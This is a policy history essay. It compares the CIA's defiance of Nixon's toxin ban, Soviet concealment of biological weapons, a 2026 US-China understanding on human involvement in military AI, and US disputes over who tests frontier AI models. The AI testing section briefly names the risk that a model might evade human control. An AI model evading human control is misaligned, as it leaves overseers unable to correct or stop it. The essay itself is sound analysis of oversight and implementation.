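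Nathan Gordon, the chemist who ran the branch responsible for the toxins, learned of Nixon's first announcement from a newspaper editorial. He and his superior, Sidney Gottlieb, agreed to wait and see. After the second announcement, Gordon drafted a memorandum for Thomas Karamessines, the head of covert operations, to send to Helms. He noted that the CIA's stock did not appear on Fort Detrick's inventory, and that he had arranged for a private laboratory in Baltimore to take it if Helms wanted to keep it. Gottlieb decided not to forward the draft, and Karamessines never signed it.

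Gordon then went to Fort Detrick and ended the project. By his account, an Army officer phoned some days later, before listing the CIA's stock for destruction, to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its five grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon consulted his project officer and a technical adviser, then accepted. About 11 grams arrived, so the Army had evidently handed over some of its own toxin. Gordon said he did not learn this until 1975. His staff put the bottles in a freezer in a locked storeroom in Washington, made no record of them and told no superior.

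The Defense Department's orders had been more careful. One of its lawyers told the Church Committee that on 9 January 1970 the department had ordered Fort Detrick's six laboratories to list all their biological agents and munitions, and had later added toxins to the order. Yet the offer to Gordon came from Fort Detrick. The committee concluded that the Defense Department might also have disobeyed orders, according to Reuters' *Senate Select Committee on CIA Says Defence Department May Have Disobeyed Orders* (1975).

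### Defiance or a lost order?

Gordon gave the senators several reasons for keeping the toxin. It had taken years of expensive work to produce, and it might be useful for medical research or a future operation. His branch also regarded it as a chemical agent rather than a biological one, and thought that Nixon's order applied only to the Defense Department.

Nixon's statements gave this last argument a little support, since he had asked the Defense Department to plan the disposal and had spoken of "military programs". The chemical argument is much weaker, because the February announcement described toxins as chemical substances and banned them anyway. Senator Walter Mondale complained that whenever the committee challenged one argument, Gordon retreated to the other. In his draft to Helms, Gordon had listed the shellfish toxin among the materials that Nixon's order put at risk. He explained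 that when he wrote the draft, his branch had not yet discussed whether the order covered the CIA, which suggests that they found the argument later. They never asked a lawyer, and nobody did any research with the toxin in the five years they had it.

It is harder to establish what Gordon's superiors told him. Helms and Karamessines testified that they had agreed to comply with Nixon's order. Karamessines said he had instructed Gottlieb to end the project and return any CIA stocks to Fort Detrick for destruction. Gordon swore that he had never received an order to destroy anything, and neither the CIA nor the committee could find a written one. Both Helms and Gordon had an interest in saying that the order had not stopped with them.

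The two accounts are partly compatible. Gottlieb may have told Gordon to close the project without saying clearly what to do with the stock. Gordon testified that he had left the Army to do whatever it saw fit with the CIA's materials, which is much weaker than an order to destroy them.

William Colby, director of the CIA by 1975, gave a version less favourable to Gordon. In June of that year the CIA had interviewed a retired official, evidently Gordon, who had run the branch in 1970. He recalled that his superior had told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. The toxin was already in Washington by then, and he left it out of the instructions he passed on. If this version is right, Gordon did receive an order and knowingly evaded it.

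Gordon was defiant in either version, because he knew what the president had announced and avoided asking anyone who might have refused him permission. But his superiors made it easy, because they did not send him Kissinger's memorandum, ask for an inventory or require proof of destruction. Gordon told the committee that if Helms had ordered a search for biological agents, he would have been "a darned fool" not to look in the storeroom. He had never inspected the storeroom, which already contained half a gram of the toxin before the delivery from Fort Detrick.

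The CIA as an institution does not seem to have resisted Nixon's decision. It gave up about a dozen other agents at Fort Detrick, and Colby's investigators found no sign of a secret order to keep the toxin. Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's inquiry, thought the chemists were so impressed by how hard the toxin was to extract that they "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Morton Halperin's theory that agencies defend their missions and budgets does not explain this motive well. A leader who has won over every agency head could still face this kind of resistance from the staff who do the work.

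### How the toxin came to light

In 1973 the CIA's leaders began telling staff to report any past activity that might be questionable. The first survey missed the toxin, but Colby kept repeating the instruction, and in April 1975 an officer mentioned the work at Fort Detrick. Investigators then searched the storerooms for proof that the Army had destroyed the stock, according to a CIA report published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. On 20 May they found the toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom. The project officer from 1970 said he could not remember how the toxin had got there.

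Colby informed the White House and Congress. He conceded at the hearings that keeping the toxin had violated Nixon's order, but he had not yet disciplined anyone, and at least one of the people involved still worked for the CIA. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that Helms called the episode "an aberration". Church was more worried by the ambiguity of the CIA's orders. His committee published its final report, *Foreign and Military Intelligence*, in April 1976, and in May the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee the intelligence agencies.

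Church overstated the case when he also accused the CIA of violating an international commitment for five years. The treaty he had in mind, the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), took effect on 26 March 1975, eight weeks before the discovery, and gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks. For most of those five years, Gordon's group was disobeying the president rather than breaking a treaty in force.

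Foreign inspectors would probably not have found a few small bottles in an eight-by-ten-foot storeroom. The CIA's own managors had missed them for five years, because so few people knew about the project and nobody had written down what it held. But a stock that small could not have changed the military balance.

### What Brezhnev authorised

The convention provided for no inspections, so even a large stock would have been hard to expose. Nixon had said in 1969 that he would seek "necessary safeguards" in the treaty Britain was proposing, according to the text in the Meselson Archive. The British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Their governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972.

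By then the Soviet government had already decided to break it. Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, says that the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. It describes a secret 1971 edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and created Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research.

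These accounts are not independent, because the two men wrote a history of the programme together. Zilinskas acknowledges that the Soviet documents from these years are still secret and that the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. But the programme could hardly have grown to 40 or 50 facilities under three ministries and Biopreparat without approval and money from the leadership. In the 1970s, then, the violation was the leadership's own policy. Graham Allison's rational actor model, which treats a state as one person pursuing a goal, explains it quite well.

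Bureaucratic politics may still explain why Brezhnev wanted such a programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, believed that Soviet biology was falling behind the West. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov promoted weapons because the leadership would not pay for much else. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, could use Ovchinnikov's science to answer colleagues who saw no need for biological weapons when the country had nuclear ones. Zilinskas also argues that Brezhnev left most of the details to the General Staff. He infers this largely from interviews in which Soviet military planners discussed other weapons but never mentioned biological ones.

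Zilinskas lists distrust of Nixon's renunciation as another cause. Soviet weapons scientists recalled the KGB, the Soviet security service, telling them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

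Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not influence the decision to violate the convention. He adds that the Central Committee papers he has seen never mention it. But those papers begin in 1986, so the omission is weak evidence about what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

### What Gorbachev knew

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and negotiated large reductions in other weapons despite opposition from his defence ministry. By November 1986 senior officials were discussing the biological weapons programme. They proposed destroying the stockpile and keeping the rest of the programme, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

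In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The information came from an insider, as it had with the CIA's toxin. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, by the journalist David Hoffman (2010), draws on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, to trace what followed.

The first dispute was over Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak in 1979 killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. It began near a military biological facility, but the government blamed tainted meat. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a proposal to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He said there had been no accident at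 the facility, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal, calling its wording unfortunate and ambiguous. Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov had had no right to disclose such information, even though only 15 people had received the draft.

Yazov's objection is an example of a defence ministry preventing diplomats from being slightly more honest. There is no sign that Gorbachev had asked for more openness, so the objection is not evidence that Yazov was defying him.

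On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors formally protested about the programme. (Leitenberg dates the protest to March.) The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman found the letter's account very selective and concluded that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. Gorbachev would have had trouble checking what he was told. The University of Maryland (2013) describes the General Staff directorate that ran the military side of the programme as a small group, and the officials who knew most about the programme also had the most reason to conceal it.

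In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a reply for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to give to James Baker, the American secretary of state. They wrote, "We have no biological weapons," according to the translation in the Meselson Archive. They also falsely denied any current activity that would breach the convention. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, calling it "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here".

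The documents show that Shevardnadze, Yazov and Zaikov all knew about the concealment. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev also knew about the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter unclear. The safest conclusion is that by 15 May 1990 at the latest, Gorbachev knew the programme existed, though perhaps not how large it was. Zaikov's selective letter may excuse some of Gorbachev's errors, but not a complete denial.

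These accounts also don't describe Gorbachev ordering the programme closed and his officials refusing. Western leaders and diplomats pressed him or Shevardnadze about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev was at his weakest then, with the Soviet republics demanding independence and hardliners among his main supporters. He may have been afraid to confront the military. If so, the military's power affected what he was willing to order, which is harder to document than disobedience.

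In January 1991 British and American experts visited some of the Soviet facilities for the first time and came away more suspicious than before. Inspections would have been far more useful against the Soviet programme than against the CIA's toxin, because inspectors might have missed a few bottles in a CIA freezer, but large laboratories were harder to explain away.

### Yeltsin's ban

Better evidence of non-implementation comes from Boris Yeltsin's time as president of Russia after the Soviet collapse. In 1992 he admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed. He promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it. That spring he banned the work. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists in its bibliography an *Izvestiya* article of 27 April headlined "This Means Work Was Under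 Way And We Were Deceived".

According to Leitenberg, the military officials who had advised Yeltsin in January to continue the programme kept their jobs. More defectors came forward, and in September the United States and Britain declared that the work was still going on. They got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled from 1993 until the implementation talks ended in 1996. The ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

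This case is consistent with Stephen Krasner's argument that agencies get their way when presidents stop paying attention. Leitenberg describes Yeltsin as "essentially oblivious" and says he had stopped involving himself in the matter long before 1996, despite repeated appeals from Bill Clinton. Yeltsin apparently thought a decree would be enough.

But the president's indifference does not explain why some facilities opened and others stayed closed, since all of them were under the same president and the same ban. American and European programmes helped convert the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, which gave outsiders access and let them confirm that the work was legitimate. The Defence Ministry's laboratories stayed closed. Foreign aid probably accounts for some of the difference, but the military also had more to protect and was better able to refuse access.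 Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it was hiding a continuing weapons programme or only the evidence of an old one.

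## US–China commitments on human control of military AI

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with artificial intelligence. The two presidents had met the day before in Shenzhen. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would have to carry out such a commitment, and Bessent has no authority over either.

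The Shenzhen understanding followed four earlier exchanges between the two governments.

| Date and place | What the two sides endorsed | Who announced it | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Talks between officials on AI risks | Both governments | Diplomats and White House staff |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House, in its account of the meeting | The leaders and their nuclear commands |
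| May 2026, Beijing | A new government dialogue on AI | The Chinese government | Still undecided in June |
| September 2026, Washington | The same dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments, in separate texts | Neither text names an agency |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | The Pentagon and the PLA |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

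American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on the newer dialogue, describes the two delegations. A senior official of the National Security Council, the president's foreign and defence policy staff, led the American delegation with the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. China sent the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department. The two sides exchanged views but issued no joint statement.

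Six months later Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In June 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima statement required little change from the American military. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy was broader than the joint statement because it also covered the information that reaches the president. Under the Lima wording, a leader with a few minutes to respond to a false warning of attack from an AI system still counts as being in control. No agency's budget or mission depended on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, so no one in the Pentagon had an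 obvious reason to object. The statement also included no means of verification.

The Geneva talks did not outlast Biden's presidency. Asia Society blames this mainly on their staffing, since the delegations were made up of generalists rather than institutions with technical knowledge of advanced AI models and authority over them. This explanation has some merit, because the State Department's envoy post disappeared after Trump took office, while the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, survived under a new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Trump had also rejected much of Biden's AI policy, and a new president can drop his predecessor's talks however well staffed they are.

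### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. When Asia Society published its briefing in June, the US government had not issued a matching statement. On 24 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to implement the two presidents' agreement on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

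The two governments put the dialogue in writing during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the preparatory exchanges on AI took place during that month's consultations on economic and trade issues. In those talks, Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

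The American and Chinese texts differ slightly on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". According to Berkowitz, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*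 (2026).

The two governments published different accounts of the same agreement within a day of the visit. Their disagreement over a name does no harm, but a similar disagreement over what it means for a human to be "involved" in an attack would matter a great deal.

Neither government specified what the incident channel was for. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel. He expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

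The September passages on AI do not mention weapons. The Chinese list covers the two armed forces in a separate final paragraph, where they agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Officers from both sides would negotiate that memorandum, so a rule on military AI could naturally go there, but Xinhua does not connect the memorandum to AI.

### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

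Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in three different ways in one interview, quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

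The first version covers every military decision made with AI. The second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the start of a major operation. Bessent was speaking on television, so he may not have intended any difference. But an agency that wanted to narrow the commitment could adopt the third version and quote the Treasury secretary in support.

Neither government appears to have published an agreed text that would settle the question. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

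Xi's own words were more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but it gives commanders no specific rule to follow. China Military, the Chinese armed forces' English-language news site, carried the same report that day under the same title (2026). State media routinely reprint official accounts of summits, so the reprint is not evidence that the PLA supports or dislikes the commitment.

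Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement. This seems optimistic, because military competition rewards speed. A missile flying at one kilometre per second that appears 15 kilometres from a ship will reach it in 15 seconds. If each navy expects the other to let machines respond within that time, neither will want its own crews to wait for an officer's approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

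Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, already sets rules on how much machines may decide. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself towards them.

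The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to use a weapon may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then picks the target.

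Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces start using them. The Pentagon's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they must satisfy themselves that the weapon will:

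- work as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts;
- complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions;
- be usable in accordance with the laws of war.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews, though not the legal check, in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, and neither do supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases by shooting at incoming missiles and similar objects. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

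Four invented cases show how the 2023 directive compares with Bessent's three versions.

| Case | Humans involved in any decision | No autonomy in major actions | A human involved in launching major operations | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches | Allowed if watching counts as involvement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without senior review |
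| An officer launches 200 drones that choose their own targets | Allowed if launching them counts as involvement | Forbidden if the attack is major | Allowed | Allowed after senior review |
| Software proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer approves each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No senior review |
| An AI system decides by itself to attack a foreign computer network | Forbidden | Forbidden if the attack is major | Forbidden if the attack is major | Not covered |

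The officer in the third case has an average of 36 seconds to judge each target and may be doing little more than agreeing with the software. Every version permits this, because a rule that requires only human involvement can be met even when the human lacks the time or information to disagree.

A June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. To match Bessent's first version, the revision would have to require human involvement and define it, rather than let the department decide what is "appropriate". It would also have to cover cyber operations and software that chooses targets. His third version would require little change to the 2023 text except on cyber operations, because officers already order the Pentagon's major operations. The Pentagon could then truthfully tell the president that American forces were complying with the Shenzhen commitment, even though they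 could go on developing the same autonomous weapons.

The Chinese armed forces might have even more room for interpretation. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the Chinese government listed the features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that humans take no part at any point in its mission and that nobody can stop it once it has started. Very few weapons fit that description. If the armed forces used this definition to apply the Shenzhen understanding, they could count almost any weapon with an off switch as under human control.

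Each country would also have trouble checking the other. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. With MIRVs, each side could at least watch for the other's flight tests. But an army can test a drone with an operator approving each shot and remove the operator later, so there may be no equivalent test to watch for. Both presidents would therefore depend on what their own armed forces told them.

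### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that neither government is well organised to carry out an agreement on AI. The people who know most about testing AI models often lack the power to make decisions, and those with the power often cannot evaluate the most advanced models, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". As a result, a president's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Asia Society treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and argues that poor organisation is an additional reason why political will may not produce results.

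On the American side, CAISI has the government's largest group of specialists in testing advanced models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release, and companies submit their models voluntarily. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, has far more influence and considerable AI expertise, but it is an awkward choice to open talks with Beijing because it spies on China. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested the AI company Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and the risk of escalation.

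Treasury Secretary Bessent, rather than any of these bodies, led the preparations because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Trump had put him in charge of. Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want a role, because the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI.

This history is enough to explain why a Treasury secretary announced a commitment on weapons. Henry Kissinger hid his back channel from the defence secretary and the chief arms negotiator, but Bessent's role is not evidence that he did the same, or that the Pentagon approved the wording.

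China has divided authority over AI among even more bodies:

| Chinese body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, data and algorithms; registration of public AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy |
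| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Policing, cybersecurity and intelligence |
| PLA | Military uses and risks |

According to Asia Society, this division is deliberate. Xi has spread responsibility for AI among senior leaders rather than giving it all to one. Cai Qi, who acts as Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the internet regulator. Vice premier Ding Xuexiang oversees research and economic planning, and He Lifeng, another vice premier, handles trade negotiations with the United States.

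The foreign ministry speaks for China in AI talks, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the PLA, the police or the economic planners. It depends on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The PLA follows AI separately. Since 2018 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has had small groups in several cities that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Even if Chinese and American diplomats agreed on what "involved" means, the foreign ministry could not order the PLA to adopt their definition.

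Xi could order the PLA to comply, however, because he chairs the Central Military Commission. The foreign ministry's weakness limits only what Chinese diplomats can settle by themselves. Asia Society also mentions recent purges in the PLA, which suggest that Xi is willing to remove senior officers. Officers may still disobey him on matters he is not watching. Boris Yeltsin was also commander-in-chief, yet the Russian military laboratories he had ordered to stop work on biological weapons kept foreign inspectors out.

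The expertise-authority gap explains trouble in the AI dialogue better than it would explain a failure to carry out the Shenzhen understanding. The dialogue is supposed to compare ways of testing advanced models, but China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The Pentagon and the PLA, by contrast, already have authority over their own weapons and know more about them than anyone else does. They would need better methods for testing how AI behaves in combat, but they could require an officer's approval for an attack without waiting for those methods.

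Asia Society's argument also does not clearly separate a lack of capacity from mistrust. Chinese researchers have said they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. A better-staffed agency would still have to decide whether to allow access.

### Is anyone opposing the commitment?

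Trump's own reluctance is the best-documented obstacle on the American side. On 24 September, during Xi's visit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. According to The Straits Times, he said around the same time that he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Opposing rules for AI companies is compatible with wanting humans to control weapons, but officials who have heard him argue against limits for months might reasonably doubt that he wants the Shenzhen understanding interpreted strictly, and if the Pentagon adopted the narrowest interpretation, it might be doing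 what he wanted.

Officials in the Trump administration have disagreed openly about AI, but these disputes do not show any agency resisting human control of weapons. Bessent had differed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over restrictions on selling AI chips to China. He played this down in the Shenzhen interview and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Officials have also fought over who should control CAISI. These disputes could delay the dialogue, because the Commerce Department is responsible for both chip controls and CAISI.

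Beijing announced the dialogue in May, but Washington did not until September. The delay could suggest that American agencies were stalling, and Asia Society took it as an early sign that the American government was less ready for the talks. Trump's reluctance would explain the delay equally well, as would a preference for announcing the dialogue when Xi came to Washington. Without documents from those months, there is no good way to choose between these explanations. Similarly, a general who says nothing about Shenzhen may object to the commitment, support it or be waiting for instructions.

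Better evidence of opposition would come from drafting and negotiation. Officials might define "involved" so that an officer who launches a drone has no further duty, or officers might refuse to discuss AI in the planned memorandum on crisis communication. Investigators would then have to ask why, since a naval officer who wants an exemption for missile defence may be protecting a weapons programme, but a crew with 15 seconds to respond also has a good reason to want one. The department's 2023 rule already allows for such systems, and people who don't object to human control anywhere else would probably resist a Shenzhen text that forbade them.

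## AI testing and limits on use inside the US government

A president who promises another country that the US will limit AI needs someone besides the armed forces to find out what new models can do and how the government is using them. American officials fought over both jobs in 2026, when several agencies competed to test models before release and the Defense Department tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of its model, Claude.

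### CAISI's work and its means

CAISI, the government's centre for testing advanced AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes it as the AI industry's primary government contact for testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers let it evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements when CAISI announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

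CAISI had about 30 staff. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. The British AI Security Institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their newest models, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

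This was partly a lack of capacity, some of it due to Congress. In June, members of the House science committee tried to authorise more money, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. No rival agency seems to have been involved. But a lack of money does not explain what happened to CAISI's leadership and publications.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department had decided on someone else. The Post's version is more plausible, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk the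 month before. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST became acting head.

### The contest over testing

Anthropic set off the contest in April by announcing that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should evaluate such models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials also considered having the Pentagon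 test every model that federal, state and local governments use.

The Commerce Department resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the struggle a "knife fight". A few days after CAISI announced its May agreements, it deleted the announcement. The White House had requested the deletion, saying the notice would conflict with an executive order Donald Trump planned to sign, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

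National security officials also disagreed with one another. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Trump had just postponed the order again when *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) described their quarrel on 22 May.

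The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing a classified process to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

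| Body | What it or its supporters wanted | Reason given | Role under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, including CAISI | To keep testing at CAISI | CAISI had the specialists and the agreements | The government consults the director of NIST |
| National Cyber Director | A new centre under the director of national intelligence | Civilian bodies should not evaluate models that can carry out cyberattacks | Consulted on the process and on which models it covers |
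| NSA | More say over evaluations | The same concern about cyberattacks | Helps to lead, and its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Faster action | Danger to the financial sector | Helps to lead |

The order does not name CAISI. It also covers only cyber abilities, so it assigns no one to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it would evade human control.

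An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days of access. This was later narrowed to 30, but it is unclear who asked for the change. The best-documented doubts are Trump's own. When he called off the signing on 21 May, he said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

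### Why CAISI stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gold adds that CAISI had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. It continued to test models.

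The security concern has some merit, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help an attacker. But CAISI had also published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser that CAISI had used these reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Senator Budd's office (2026) published the letter on 26 June. In it, he supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The officials could have withheld sensitive details and let CAISI publish the rest.

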